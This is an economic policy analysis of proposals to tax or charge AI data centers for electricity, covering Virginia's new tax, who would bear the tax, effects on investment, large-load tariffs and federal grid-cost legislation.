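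Data centers almost certainly used more electricity than the $26 million in tax accounts for. At 1.1 cents per kWh, that amount covers 2.4 billion kWh, or an average demand of about 1,590 MW over the two months. JLARC estimated the industry's 2024 demand at about 5,050 MW, based on utilities' forecasts of peak load. Even if average use was well below that peak, most of the gap must have come from electricity that the state had not yet taxed.

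One likely reason for the shortfall is that utilities had little time to work out which customers counted as data centers and change their bills. The commission had 60 days after the budget passed to write its guidelines, and the first payments were due in September. If that is the reason, the state should recover most of the missing money later, but the shortfall could last much longer if it comes from companies that dispute whether they are data centers. At the pace of the first two months, the tax would raise about $156 million a year and leave the budget $444 million short.

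This is a warning about timing for Warren's proposal. Virginia has few utilities, and they already meter these customers, yet the state still collected about a quarter of what it expected at first. Salinas's tax would take effect nationwide the day after it became law.

### Where the money goes

Spanberger said the compromise would ensure that the industry "pays its fair share and does not drive up costs for Virginia families" (Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026)). But the tax has little to do with protecting families from higher costs, because its revenue goes into the general fund and none of it automatically goes toward lowering power bills. Bacon's Rebellion's *Assembly To Data Centers* also objects that none of the revenue pays for new power plants or transmission lines.

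The budget deal also included rebates for ratepayers, funded by nearly half of the state's revenue from the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative rather than by the tax. Virginia was about to rejoin the program, in which power plants in northeastern states pay for their carbon emissions, and Dominion planned to add about $13 a month to household bills to cover the cost.

By October, Democrats were presenting the electricity tax as a way to pay for health care. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, reports that the tax was helping to lower insurance costs for 200,000 Virginians. This fits Warren's argument fairly well, since she lists health care among the uses for AI tax revenue. But 200,000 people are only about 2% of the state's population, and many other Virginians have seen their power bills rise.

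Yancey worries that Virginia now has a financial interest in more data centers. The $600 million cap reduces this concern. If existing data centers already use enough electricity to reach the cap, the state gets nothing more from this tax when another one opens. The state still has a strong interest in keeping the data centers it has and in raising the cap as the industry grows. People who depend on the cheaper insurance would also have a reason to oppose letting the tax expire in 2028.

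In December, Cornett, a Republican legislator, said he would introduce a bill to send the proceeds to residential utility customers instead. That would do what Warren seemed to promise much more directly. Virginia has roughly 3.4 million households, so an equal split of $600 million would give each about $175 a year. This is eight times the $22 per household that a one-cent federal tax would provide, because Virginia has so many data centers for its population. It works out to about $15 a month, slightly more than the $13 a month that Dominion planned to add for carbon costs.

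The Senate's Democratic leaders told Cardinal News that the bill was unlikely to pass (Beyer, 2026, *Cornett says he’ll introduce a bill*). Legislators would have to find the money for health care elsewhere, and taking away a benefit people already have is usually harder than never offering it. If Congress wants a federal tax to pay families directly, it would do better to write that into the original bill than to add it later.

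### The decisions due before 2028

After the budget vote, Virginia senators promised to keep trying to repeal the exemption, according to *Senate, House pass $600M/year electricity consumption tax* (Andrews, 2026). A joint legislative subcommittee on tax policy is studying the exemption and other ways to raise money from data centers, with recommendations due on 15 December 2026. The subcommittee will have JLARC's estimate of 22 cents on the dollar, but very little evidence about the new tax beyond its first few months of collections.

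The budget also requires the State Corporation Commission to report every year on utilities' contracts with data centers and the electric load involved. Those reports should make it possible to check whether companies are paying tax on all the electricity they use.

They will be much less useful for judging whether the tax has driven away investment. Companies choose sites and order equipment years ahead, so most data centers that open in Virginia before July 2028 were already in progress when the tax passed. A company planning a new one could reasonably expect the tax to end before its building reached full power, or Virginia to replace it with something more expensive. If construction continues at the same pace through 2028, that will be only weak evidence that a permanent tax would be harmless, particularly while the state still waives sales tax on the equipment.

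## Who would bear the tax and whether it would slow AI investment

Virginia's tax is too new to test Warren's claims that the richest technology companies would bear her tax and that the US would stay competitive in AI. The first claim is about tax incidence, meaning who ends up poorer because of a tax, not who sends the payment. Amazon might send the government $100 million and then raise its cloud prices enough to get most of it back.

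### How buyers and sellers share a tax

Elasticity measures how strongly people respond to a price. If the price of computing rises by 1% and customers buy 2% less, their demand elasticity is 2. (Economists often write it as −2, but only the size matters here.) Supply elasticity is the same measure for sellers. In a competitive market, the two elasticities determine how buyers and sellers share a small tax:

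Buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Sellers bear the rest. Whichever side responds less to price bears more of the tax, because it has fewer ways to avoid it.

Suppose a cloud company rents out an AI chip for $4 an hour, and the chip draws 2 kW, including its share of the cooling. A tax of one cent per kWh adds two cents an hour to the company's costs. If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers bear 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, of the tax. The hourly price rises by 1.5 cents, the company keeps 0.5 cents less per hour, and customers rent about 0.4% fewer hours.

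If the company can hardly expand, its supply elasticity might be only 0.2. Buyers then bear 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1), or 17%, of the tax. The price rises by a third of a cent, and rentals fall by less than 0.1%.

Supply is usually less elastic in the short run. A company that already owns its chips will keep running them as long as they earn more than they cost to run, so it has little choice but to pay the tax. But it can make its next data center smaller or build it in another country.

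Warren's two claims are therefore linked. If supply barely responds to price, the companies bear the tax and keep building almost as much as before, but the more supply responds, the more of the tax customers bear and the less companies build.

### Who might end up poorer

Shareholders would probably bear most of the tax at first, minus the 21 cents per dollar that companies would save in corporate income tax. This fits Warren's aim fairly well because wealthy households own most US stock, although pension funds and ordinary retirement accounts also hold a lot.

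Over several years, more of the cost would reach cloud customers, including hospitals, banks and startups, through higher prices. A federal tax would apply to the US data centers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google alike, so customers couldn't avoid the increase by switching between them.

Among AI users, those who can't easily do without it would bear the most tax. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading AI computing like a commodity, ranks independent developers as the most responsive to price, followed by people who use chatbots, then businesses with AI built into their software, and finally users of medical diagnosis or industrial robots, who hardly respond at all. The ranking is based on judgment rather than measurement, but it seems plausible. It would mean, contrary to Warren's aims, that a hospital relying on AI bears more of the tax than a hobbyist who can stop using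 it.

Chip makers could lose if the tax makes their chips less profitable to run. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates that a 1,000 MW data center would hold 3,557 racks (cabinets of servers) of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Foxconn puts the price of each rack at $9.1 million. The tax on one rack over five years of nonstop use would be about $123,000, or 1.4% of its price. Nvidia could offset that with a small price cut, but it has no reason to while buyers compete for its chips.

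Land with a good grid connection is scarce, and a tax would lower the price companies are willing to pay for it. A state tax would hurt landowners more than a federal one, because companies could avoid it by building in another state.

Data center workers would probably bear very little of the tax. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which summarizes research by the investment firm Bernstein, describes labor costs at a finished site as negligible, so cutting wages wouldn't recover much of the tax. Electricians and other construction workers could lose more, because they would have less work if companies built less.

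### A small landlord with a rich tenant

Suppose a small company owns a 20 MW data center and rents the whole building to a hyperscaler. If the data center runs at 80% of capacity, the tax comes to $1.4 million a year. If the lease passes electricity costs and taxes on to the tenant, the hyperscaler pays immediately. If the lease sets a fixed price for ten years, the landlord pays until it ends. A landlord earning $4 million a year from the building would lose about a third of its profit, while the tenant got the gains from AI. When the lease came up for renewal, the landlord could probably raise the rent, since competing landlords would owe the tax too.

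Tax relief for small operators could also benefit the tenant. If each company's first 100 million kWh a year were untaxed, this landlord would owe only $400,000. If the hyperscaler owned the building, it would owe the full $1.4 million, because it would already have used its own allowance elsewhere. As a tenant, it could demand part of the $1 million difference as lower rent, and it would have a reason to rent from many small landlords instead of building its own data centers.

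Sweden faced a similar question about who counts as the electricity user when it gave data centers a tax break on electricity from 2017 to 2023. *Assessing the welfare effects of electricity tax exemptions in general equilibrium* (Johansson, Kriström and Falck, 2023) reports that the tax agency clarified in 2018 that the user is whoever controls the servers, so a landlord renting out space did not qualify. If Congress wrote the same rule into a tax, the hyperscaler would owe it rather than the small landlord. The Swedish agency in effect reversed some exemptions it had already granted, which is a good reason to define the user in the original bill.

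### One cent against the cost of an AI data center

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that a typical American AI data center with 1,000 MW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, with the cost of the servers and buildings spread over their useful lives. The modeled site pays 8.34 cents per kWh and uses about 7.1 billion kWh a year, including cooling, so a tax of one cent per kWh would cost it $71 million a year.

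| Tax per kWh | Yearly tax | Increase in power price | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1¢ | $71 million | 12% | 0.8% |
| 4.5¢ | $319 million | 54% | 3.8% |
| 6¢ | $425 million | 72% | 5.0% |
| 12¢ | $851 million | 144% | 10.0% |

The site costs about $1.20 for every kilowatt-hour it uses, and only 8 cents of that is for electricity. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would add between 0.5% and 1% to the total cost, depending on how long the servers last. Epoch AI's total would be about $13 billion if they lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

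Foxconn's figures lead to a similar answer. The company estimates that a 1,000 MW site with Vera Rubin chips would cost up to $47 billion to build, with a yearly electricity bill of $1.3 billion and a yearly loss in hardware value of six times that. Even if the site ran at full power all year, it would owe $88 million in tax, just under 1% of the combined yearly cost of electricity and hardware, $9.1 billion. Foxconn's electricity bill implies a price of about 15 cents per kWh, far above the US industrial average, but a lower price would hardly change the result.

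Relative to total cost, the tax would weigh less on the expensive AI sites that Warren most wants to reach than on data centers with cheaper equipment. Johansson and colleagues cite estimates that electricity makes up 30% to 50% of a data center's operating costs, which normally exclude the purchase of servers. A 12% higher power price would therefore raise operating costs by about 4% to 6%.

### The rate at which companies might move

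A company could avoid a federal tax only by building abroad, not by choosing Texas over Virginia. If a foreign site were as good in every other way, even a one-cent tax might be enough to make the company choose it. If the foreign site cost 5% more to build and run, the tax would have to reach 6 cents before building there saved money.

Companies could also stay and use less electricity. The few studies that Johansson and colleagues found suggest that a 1% higher electricity price reduces data centers' use by 0.1% to 0.4%, at least in the short run. On those figures, a tax of one cent would reduce use by roughly 1% to 5%, and a tax of 4.5 cents (the rate needed to raise about $100 per household) by roughly 5% to 20%. The second range is much less certain, because nobody has observed such a large increase in the US. A tax of one or two cents seems unlikely to change where companies build or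 how much they build, but at 5 or 6 cents there would be a serious risk of both.

The closest test is in Finland, where the government proposed raising the tax on data center electricity from 0.05 to 2.24 euro cents per kWh (an increase of about 2.5 US cents), according to RegFollower. Google paused its expansion there over the proposal, according to *Google pauses Finland expansion over government proposal to raise tax* (Kavanagh, 2025). Finland adopted the change anyway in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the IEA's *Lowering electricity tax level of class II*.

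That September, Google announced that it would spend €13 billion on four Finnish sites in 2027 and 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites*). *Google to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure in Finland* (Hale, 2026) reports that this is the company's largest single investment in Europe.

This is weaker evidence than the timing suggests. Finland had planned to replace the old tax break with new aid, and dropped that plan only about a week before Google's announcement (Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026) gives the date as 1 September). Google must have done most of its planning while it still expected some compensation. It also secured a 22-year nuclear power agreement, which may have mattered more than the tax. Still, Google went ahead after the aid was gone, at a tax rate more than twice what Salinas proposes.

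The trade magazine Intelligent Data Centres warned that even modest changes in energy prices can reshape investment decisions, and said Sweden's market slowed after the government cut its incentives. But Mistral, a French AI company, has since committed €1.2 billion to a Swedish site, a decision the think tank interface attributes to the country's relatively cheap, low-carbon electricity. Sweden could end its tax break and still have cheaper power than most of its competitors.

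Within the US, companies consider more than the price of power when deciding where to build. By mid-2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 MW of data centers in New York, even though power is cheaper in Texas, according to *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026). Many of those projects may never open, particularly since the requests led New York to pause permits for sites above 50 MW. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, a research review by Ma (2026), identifies available power as the main constraint on where companies build and ranks tax incentives much lower.

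State tax breaks probably influence the choice between similar states. In Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers* (2026), two advisers at the tax firm Ryan argue that heavy construction in Virginia, Texas and Nevada shows how effective incentives are. But most states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, so the exemption alone can't explain why those three attract so much construction. Companies can also choose another state far more easily than they can leave the country, so they would probably respond less to a federal tax than to state tax differences.

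### Objections from senators, industry and the Tax Foundation

Not all Republicans share Senator Rounds's fear that a tax would slow AI development or send it abroad, to China's benefit. Hawley, who joined Warren in requesting data center statistics, told Roll Call that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad".

A one-cent tax would probably slow AI investment, but only very slightly. Suppose a 0.8% increase in cost led companies to build 0.8% less. Data centers' electricity use is on course to grow 29% this year, so the industry would reach any given size less than two weeks later than without the tax. If companies responded three times as strongly, the delay would be about five weeks.

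A company that moved abroad to avoid the tax would need land, permits and a grid connection there, and would have to leave its existing buildings behind. If it moved to Finland to avoid a one-cent American tax, it would pay more than twice as much tax there. New training sites are the most likely to move abroad, because training an AI model far from its users is fairly easy. Services that have to respond instantly work better near their customers.

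American companies seem unlikely to move their most valuable work to China, so Rounds's stronger point is that Chinese companies might catch up while American ones slow down. But China's advantage is mainly its power supply. Fortune (2025) quotes Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology who had toured the country's AI hubs, as saying that people there treat available energy as a given. Repealing a one-cent tax would not connect an American data center to the grid any sooner.

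The industry's complaint that it already pays plenty of tax is partly right. Broadband Breakfast says data center companies pay significant sales and property taxes, though the amounts vary a lot by location. In some places, such as Loudoun County, data centers pay for a large share of local government. But Epoch AI assumes no sales tax in its model because most states exempt the equipment, and advisers at Ryan write that developers can often achieve an "extremely low indirect tax rate". Local taxes also don't help families in other states whose bills rise.

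Real estate companies object to singling out data centers for taxation. When Wyden proposed ending several federal tax benefits for data centers and taxing their revenue, Real Estate Roundtable's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026) called the changes "discriminatory tax penalties". The same objection applies to Warren's proposal, under which a data center would be taxed on electricity that an aluminum smelter could use tax-free. She could reply that the tax is meant to share the gains from AI, but that defense is weaker for a data center that runs payroll software.

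In a Senate Finance Committee white paper (2026), Wyden argues that demand is so strong that data centers no longer need special incentives. He also says his plan would not endanger the country's lead in AI. The data center boom supports his view for small taxes, but it doesn't show how large a tax would slow the industry.

Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson make the competition argument in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, an August 2026 article for the Tax Foundation, a center-right think tank. The article covers Wyden's plan and a bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia that would make data centers deduct equipment costs more slowly. It doesn't analyze an electricity tax, but one of its points also applies to Warren's proposal. A tax on American data centers doesn't reach those abroad, so it gives companies a reason to build there. Congress could try to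 tax AI services that Americans buy from foreign data centers, but it would need to know how much electricity those services used.

By their own estimate, Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and make the economy less than 0.05% smaller in the long run. A one-cent electricity tax would raise about the same amount at this year's level of use, but the comparison is rough because the two taxes affect different decisions. They also model data center equipment much like other computer equipment, so their estimate probably misses any special harm from falling behind in AI.

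### Whether power limits building more than cost does

If companies can't get enough power for the data centers they already want, a small tax may hardly reduce construction. Suppose a region's grid has room for ten new data centers and twenty companies each want to build one. If the tax deterred two of them, eighteen would still compete for the ten connections. The region would still get ten data centers, and the tax would take some of the profit from having a connection.

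Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes grid connection as the main bottleneck. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. In Texas, the data centers seeking a connection in October 2025 would have drawn 143,500 MW, compared with the main grid's record demand of 85,900 MW. Much of that queue consists of speculative or duplicate requests, so it overstates the shortage.

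Delay also costs far more than the tax. The Information points out that the longer a data center takes to open, the harder it is to earn a return on it. By Foxconn's figures, the hardware at a 1,000 MW site would lose about $650 million in value if it sat unused for a month, which is more than the site would pay in seven years of a one-cent tax.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* points to the institute's December 2025 argument that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. If that is right, companies can expand more easily, and customers would bear more of the tax. But companies that get around the grid by paying extra for power are unlikely to cancel a project over one more cent. The bottleneck may also ease as utilities build. Ma finds signs that new power plants follow a county's first data center by about three years, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out that data centers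 have no effect. A permanent tax would affect investment more once grid connections became easier to get.

Financing could come to limit data center construction more than power does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Even a profitable company in that position would have to borrow more or build less to pay a new tax. But the tax would be small compared with investment. All U.S. data centers together would owe about $3 billion this year, around 0.5% of the $581 billion that Goldman Sachs expects a few hyperscalers alone to invest.

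### Efficiency and on-site generation

Sweden ended its tax break partly to push data centers to save electricity, according to the accounting firm PwC. A tax of one cent per kWh would give American operators only a small extra incentive. A company that saved 30 million kWh a year by improving its cooling would save $2.5 million without the tax, at Epoch AI's power price, and another $300,000 with it. That might justify a few upgrades that were not quite worth their cost before.

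Johansson and colleagues see limited room for quick savings because a data center's design largely determines its efficiency. Companies can buy more efficient servers later. But a company that can't get more grid power will often use the electricity it saves to run more chips, so its total electricity use and its tax may not fall.

A tax exemption for on-site generation would give companies another reason to pursue it. Grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable, according to Works in Progress, yet 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power, often to open sooner. Elon Musk's xAI could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened its Memphis data center in 2024, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that waits for new turbines have stretched toward seven years, so few companies could do the same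 quickly now.

The exemption would matter more for turbines that companies already own. The plan in Memphis was to switch to grid power once the connection was ready and keep the turbines as backup. If 422 MW of turbines ran at 80% of capacity, an exemption from a tax of one cent per kWh would save their owner about $30 million a year, which might persuade it to keep burning gas after connecting to the grid. Salinas's bill avoids this problem by taxing both kinds of power at the same rate.

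## Charging data centers for grid costs instead of taxing them

A federal tax on data center electricity would barely change household power bills. State commissions set rates to cover what a utility spends, and a tax paid to the Treasury doesn't reduce that spending. If a utility builds a line for a data center at a cost of $15 million a year, and Congress collects $7 million a year in tax from the site, the utility still has to recover $15 million from its customers. Bills would fall only if Congress returned the revenue to ratepayers or if the tax made data centers use less electricity, and the second effect would be small at one cent per kWh.

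If the utility charges the data center for the line instead, everyone else's rates don't change. But the data center owes the same $15 million whether it earns its owner $10 million a year or $10 billion, so families get no share of the gains from AI. Warren asked for charges in her inquiry and for a tax in her op-ed, but the tax would not keep the cost of the line out of other customers' rates.

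### What a large-load tariff requires

In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved a large-load tariff to make data centers cover the costs they cause. It applies to new sites of more than 25 MW served by AEP Ohio, the utility in Columbus and a sister company of Indiana Michigan Power.

The most important clause sets a minimum bill. A data center tells the utility how much power it wants, and the utility builds for that amount. In Ohio, the data center then pays grid charges on at least 85% of that amount, even if it uses less. The usual minimum is 80% to 90%, according to *Federal Transmission Pricing*, a presentation by the power consulting firm Grid Strategies. At a hypothetical price of $6 per kilowatt a month, a site that reserved 100 MW would owe at least $510,000 a month. Without the minimum, a site that needed only 40 MW would pay $240,000, and other customers would have to make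 up the difference.

The minimum lasts as long as the contract, which in Ohio is up to 12 years, including up to four years for the site to reach full power. Grid Strategies says contracts typically last 10 to 20 years. Utilities recover the cost of lines and substations over several decades, so even a 20-year contract can end before customers have finished paying for the equipment.

Ohio charges an exit fee to a data center that cancels its contract or can't meet its obligations, because a long contract gives no protection if the company can cancel it for free. If the site in the example left with five years to go, it would have $30.6 million of minimum payments outstanding. A utility could reasonably accept less if it found another customer for the same equipment.

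Tariffs also require collateral, because the company that signs the contract may be a new subsidiary with hardly any assets. The company can put down a deposit, get a letter of credit from a bank, or have its parent guarantee the debt. Ohio asks for proof that the data center can afford its commitments. These requirements matter most for developers who reserve power before finding a tenant.

Finally, the customer pays for equipment that only it needs, such as a substation. Some tariffs require payment before construction starts. This clause is the easiest to enforce and probably the least important, since commissions often charge large customers for their own substations anyway. It doesn't cover lines elsewhere on the network that other customers also use.

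### Early results

The clearest effect of Ohio's tariff has been to shrink the queue of data centers seeking power. Requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30,000 MW to about 13,000 MW once companies had to accept the new terms. Many of the dropped projects were probably speculative, since a serious developer is unlikely to abandon a billion-dollar plan because it has to pay for the power it reserved. Others may have moved to places with easier terms. Either way, the utility has less reason to build for customers who never arrive, and a shorter queue should also make PJM's forecasts more realistic.

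It is much harder to show that the tariff has lowered anyone's bill. It covers only new contracts, and a site that signed one in 2025 may not reach full power until near the end of the decade.

Some evidence suggests that large customers can lower bills if they pay enough. PG&E, a California utility, estimates that each 1,000 MW of new data center demand may save its customers 1% to 2% on monthly bills in the long term, according to a memo hosted by the data center company CloudHQ. In Georgia, the chairman of the state's utility commission credited revenue from large customers with helping to freeze Georgia Power's base rates for several years. CloudHQ has an interest in publicizing both cases, and PG&E's figure is a forecast. The memo does acknowledge that the savings can disappear when serving a new customer requires unusually expensive equipment.

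Regulators can probably be strict with data centers. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) describes them as "relatively price-insensitive", so a utility that makes them cover their grid costs is unlikely to lose many that it would want to keep.

### Costs that a tariff can't reach

Ohio's minimum bill covers only grid charges. AEP Ohio delivers electricity, but its customers buy the electricity itself at prices that depend on PJM's markets. A data center can therefore comply with the tariff and pay for its own capacity, yet still raise the capacity price for households from New Jersey to Illinois.

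Ohio's commission also has no power over how PJM divides the cost of regional power lines among states. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), the state's consumer advocate, has challenged PJM's current method in a complaint to FERC, arguing that it "socializes to all customers costs that data centers, not existing customers, are driving". The office argues that data centers should pay 100% of the upfront cost of network upgrades, with appropriate credits, and also pay for their continuing use of the system.

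In its July response, PJM (2026) called the issues significant and urged FERC to rule promptly, because leaving them unresolved could make it harder to site lines that the grid needs. FERC had issued a broader order on large customers in June. Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs* presents the order as helping Maryland, but Howland's (2026) *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* reports that advocates from five states complained that FERC had not addressed who pays for network upgrades.

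Requiring data centers to bring new supply would address the capacity price more directly. If a data center adds 500 MW of demand and pays for slightly more than 500 MW of new plants that can run when the grid is under the most strain, the auction price should stay roughly the same. The extra capacity covers the reserve. The plants have to be new because when a company buys the output of an existing nuclear plant, other customers have to replace the power that plant used to supply them.

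The plants also have to open on time, which is difficult when waits for gas turbines have grown to nearly seven years. A data center could start sooner if it agreed to shut down whenever the region ran short of power. PJM proposed a similar plan, which would cut power to large customers that had not matched their demand with new generation. FERC rejected most of it in October. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.

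Households are still only partly protected because states regulate the data center's contract, while FERC regulates the market through which its demand raises other people's bills. The Energy Department has pressed PJM to narrow this gap. It told FERC that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or get canceled could help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026).

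*Power for the People*, a fact sheet from Rep. Paul Tonko's office on a bill in Congress, describes a gentler approach. Grid operators would put data centers in a separate queue and give priority to those that bring their own new power plants and batteries. A company in a hurry would have a strong reason to bring them, because a month's delay costs so much. But a company willing to wait could still add demand without adding supply.

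### A pledge without enforcement

President Trump first tried to protect ratepayers through the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, announced on 4 March 2026. Large technology companies agreed to "provide for their own power needs", as Inside Climate News puts it, by securing dedicated supply. If they all did this with new plants, the pledge would protect households in PJM's region better than Ohio's tariff, because it covers generation as well as the grid.

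On 23 July, Trump announced that more than 200 signers had joined the pledge, including governors, utilities and data center developers. *Understanding The Fraught Politics Of Powering AI* (Worland, 2026) points out that the pledge is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, and calls it "tinkering around the edges". A company that keeps its promise by paying for a new power plant also has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't. Since most contracts between data centers and utilities are confidential, the public would have trouble telling which companies had kept their promise.

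Two Republican senators submitted a concurrent resolution on the pledge three weeks after its launch, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Such a resolution can express Congress's opinion but doesn't have the force of law. But critics of PJM have cited the pledge in a letter urging FERC to change how PJM divides grid costs.

### The House bill and its Senate rivals

The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. The bill is much weaker than its name and that majority suggest. It would amend a 1978 utility law to require state regulators to consider making data center builders pay for the grid upgrades their sites need (Quartz, 2026). E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* explains that regulators could then reject the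 idea, and that states with comparable policies could qualify for an exemption. Data centers would therefore pay more under the bill only if their states chose to charge them.

The bill originally covered any customer with a peak demand of 100 MW or more. A House committee narrowed it to data centers, even though the industry has long wanted the same treatment as other large power users. E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* reports that Google and Microsoft had backed the bill. The Data Center Coalition objected that the change would leave Americans exposed to the cost of growth in other industries, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. The coalition has a point, because a large factory can need the same substation and raise the same capacity price. But this argument is stronger against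 grid charges that apply only to data centers than against Warren's tax, which is also meant to share the gains from AI.

The next day, Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked an attempt to pass the House bill in the Senate. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* reports that he thought the bill didn't go far enough and proposed an alternative.

Other senators had already gone further. In February, Hawley and Blumenthal, who have each worked with Warren on data centers, introduced a bill to guarantee that data centers would not raise consumers' rates, according to Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026). *GRID Act* (2026), the bill text published by Sen. Josh Hawley's office, would make owners of existing data centers that use any grid power apply for a "Zero Rate Effect Certificate". Federal officials would study how utilities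 divide the cost of serving each site and how much the site adds to peak demand.

If officials took "zero" literally, this would cover the costs that tariffs miss, but it might be impossible to meet in PJM's region, where almost any large site raises the auction price a little unless it brings new supply. Officials would also have to estimate each site's effect on prices, and researchers don't yet agree on the effect of all data centers together.

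A milder Senate proposal, the Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act*, would let large customers volunteer to pay for major transmission lines in return for service on them. That could help a company that wants to open sooner, but it would do little about a company that prefers to share the cost with everyone else.

### The law Trump signed in December

Heinrich got much stronger terms in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the permitting bill that he and three other senators unveiled on 30 September. *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (Harder, 2026) describes the original version, under which new data centers of at least 20 MW would have to cover the extra costs they impose on the power system, including generation, storage, transmission and distribution. If they stopped buying power before the utility had recovered the cost of its equipment,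 they would still owe money for it. Utilities would also need financial guarantees before building for them. In effect, the bill would have made the main clauses of a large-load tariff a national minimum.

The bill also changed how data centers pay for transmission. Since 1994, FERC has generally not let a utility charge a customer for both a share of the existing network and the full cost of expanding it, reasoning that this would charge the customer twice for the same capacity. An article in Utility Dive argues that for data centers these are separate costs, one for the existing network and the other for upgrades that a new customer makes necessary.

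Suppose a network costs $1 billion a year, a new data center will account for 5% of its use, and upgrades for that data center cost another $80 million a year. If all customers split the $1.08 billion total in proportion to their use, the data center pays $54 million and the other customers' costs rise by $26 million. If the data center instead pays 5% of the original network's cost plus all of the upgrades, it pays $130 million and the other customers' costs fall by $50 million.

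*Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers under the bill as introduced, $35 billion more than under current policy. The extra money would reduce other customers' transmission charges. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, supported the research. The estimate depends on forecasts of how many data centers will open, and utilities have just cut some of their forecasts sharply.

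Harder adds that regulators could charge large data centers more than the extra costs they cause and use the surplus to lower other people's bills. This surcharge would be very close to a tax whose revenue goes to ratepayers. It differs from Warren's proposal mainly in who sets the rate and who gets the money. Regulators would return the surplus to power customers, while Congress could spend the tax revenue on anything.

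One technology industry official called parts of the bill an "unprecedented level of discriminatory treatment" and warned that it could push developers to build off the grid. This risk is a weakness of grid charges, although a site with no grid connection also doesn't need a new substation from the utility. A tax that covers on-site generation, like Salinas's or Virginia's, doesn't give companies this reason to leave the grid.

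The Senate amended the bill and passed it by 62 votes to 33 in November. The House approved it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favor (Geman, *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*, 2026). Trump signed it into law two days later (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The version that passed assigns the transmission costs that utilities incur for eligible "computational-load customers" to those customers (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026).

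Data centers won't start paying more right away. Geman reports that FERC and other agencies now have to write the rules, and expects a lobbying fight over data center payments. The definition of "extra cost" could matter most. Regulators can look up the price of a new power plant for a data center, but they have to estimate how much data centers raise the capacity price that other customers pay. If the rules leave out that increase, data centers won't be charged for the largest cost that Monitoring Analytics has measured.

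The rest of the law could raise or lower electricity bills. It shortens environmental reviews and gives federal regulators more authority over large transmission projects. In July, University of Chicago economist Michael Greenstone had called for more federal authority of this kind and urged policymakers to rethink the whole electricity system instead of only shielding customers from data centers. More plants and lines should lower prices, but data centers can use the new supply too. Opponents quoted in *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight* (Lavelle, 2026) fear that the law will speed up data center construction.

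### One 500 MW data center under a tax and a charge

Suppose a 500 MW data center runs at 80% of capacity and uses 3.5 billion kWh a year. The costs in this example are invented. The data center's new substation costs the utility $10 million a year. Without a special tariff, the utility spreads this among its customers, so the data center pays $1 million and everyone else pays $9 million. The data center also raises the regional capacity price by $5 per MW per day. Other customers in the region buy 40,000 MW, so they pay $73 million a year more. In total, other customers pay an extra $82 million a year.

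Now suppose the data center has to bring 500 MW of new capacity. The new plant must earn $500 per MW per day to be worth building, but the auction pays only $325. The data center covers the difference, about $32 million a year.

| Policy | Extra cost to other customers | Left for public spending | Extra cost to the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax or special charge | $82 million | None | None |
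| 1¢ tax, spent on other programs | $82 million | $35 million | $35 million |
| 1¢ tax, returned to the region's customers | $47 million | None | $35 million |
| Large-load tariff | $73 million | None | $9 million |
| Tariff and new supply | None | None | $41 million |
| Tariff, new supply and 1¢ tax | None | $35 million | $76 million |

The tariff alone fixes the smaller problem. Returning the tax to local customers helps them more, but repaying the full $82 million would take a rate of about 2.3 cents, which would cost the data center twice as much as the tariff and new supply together. The tax costs more because it has to repay customers for the increase in the price that existing plants receive, while new supply prevents that increase.

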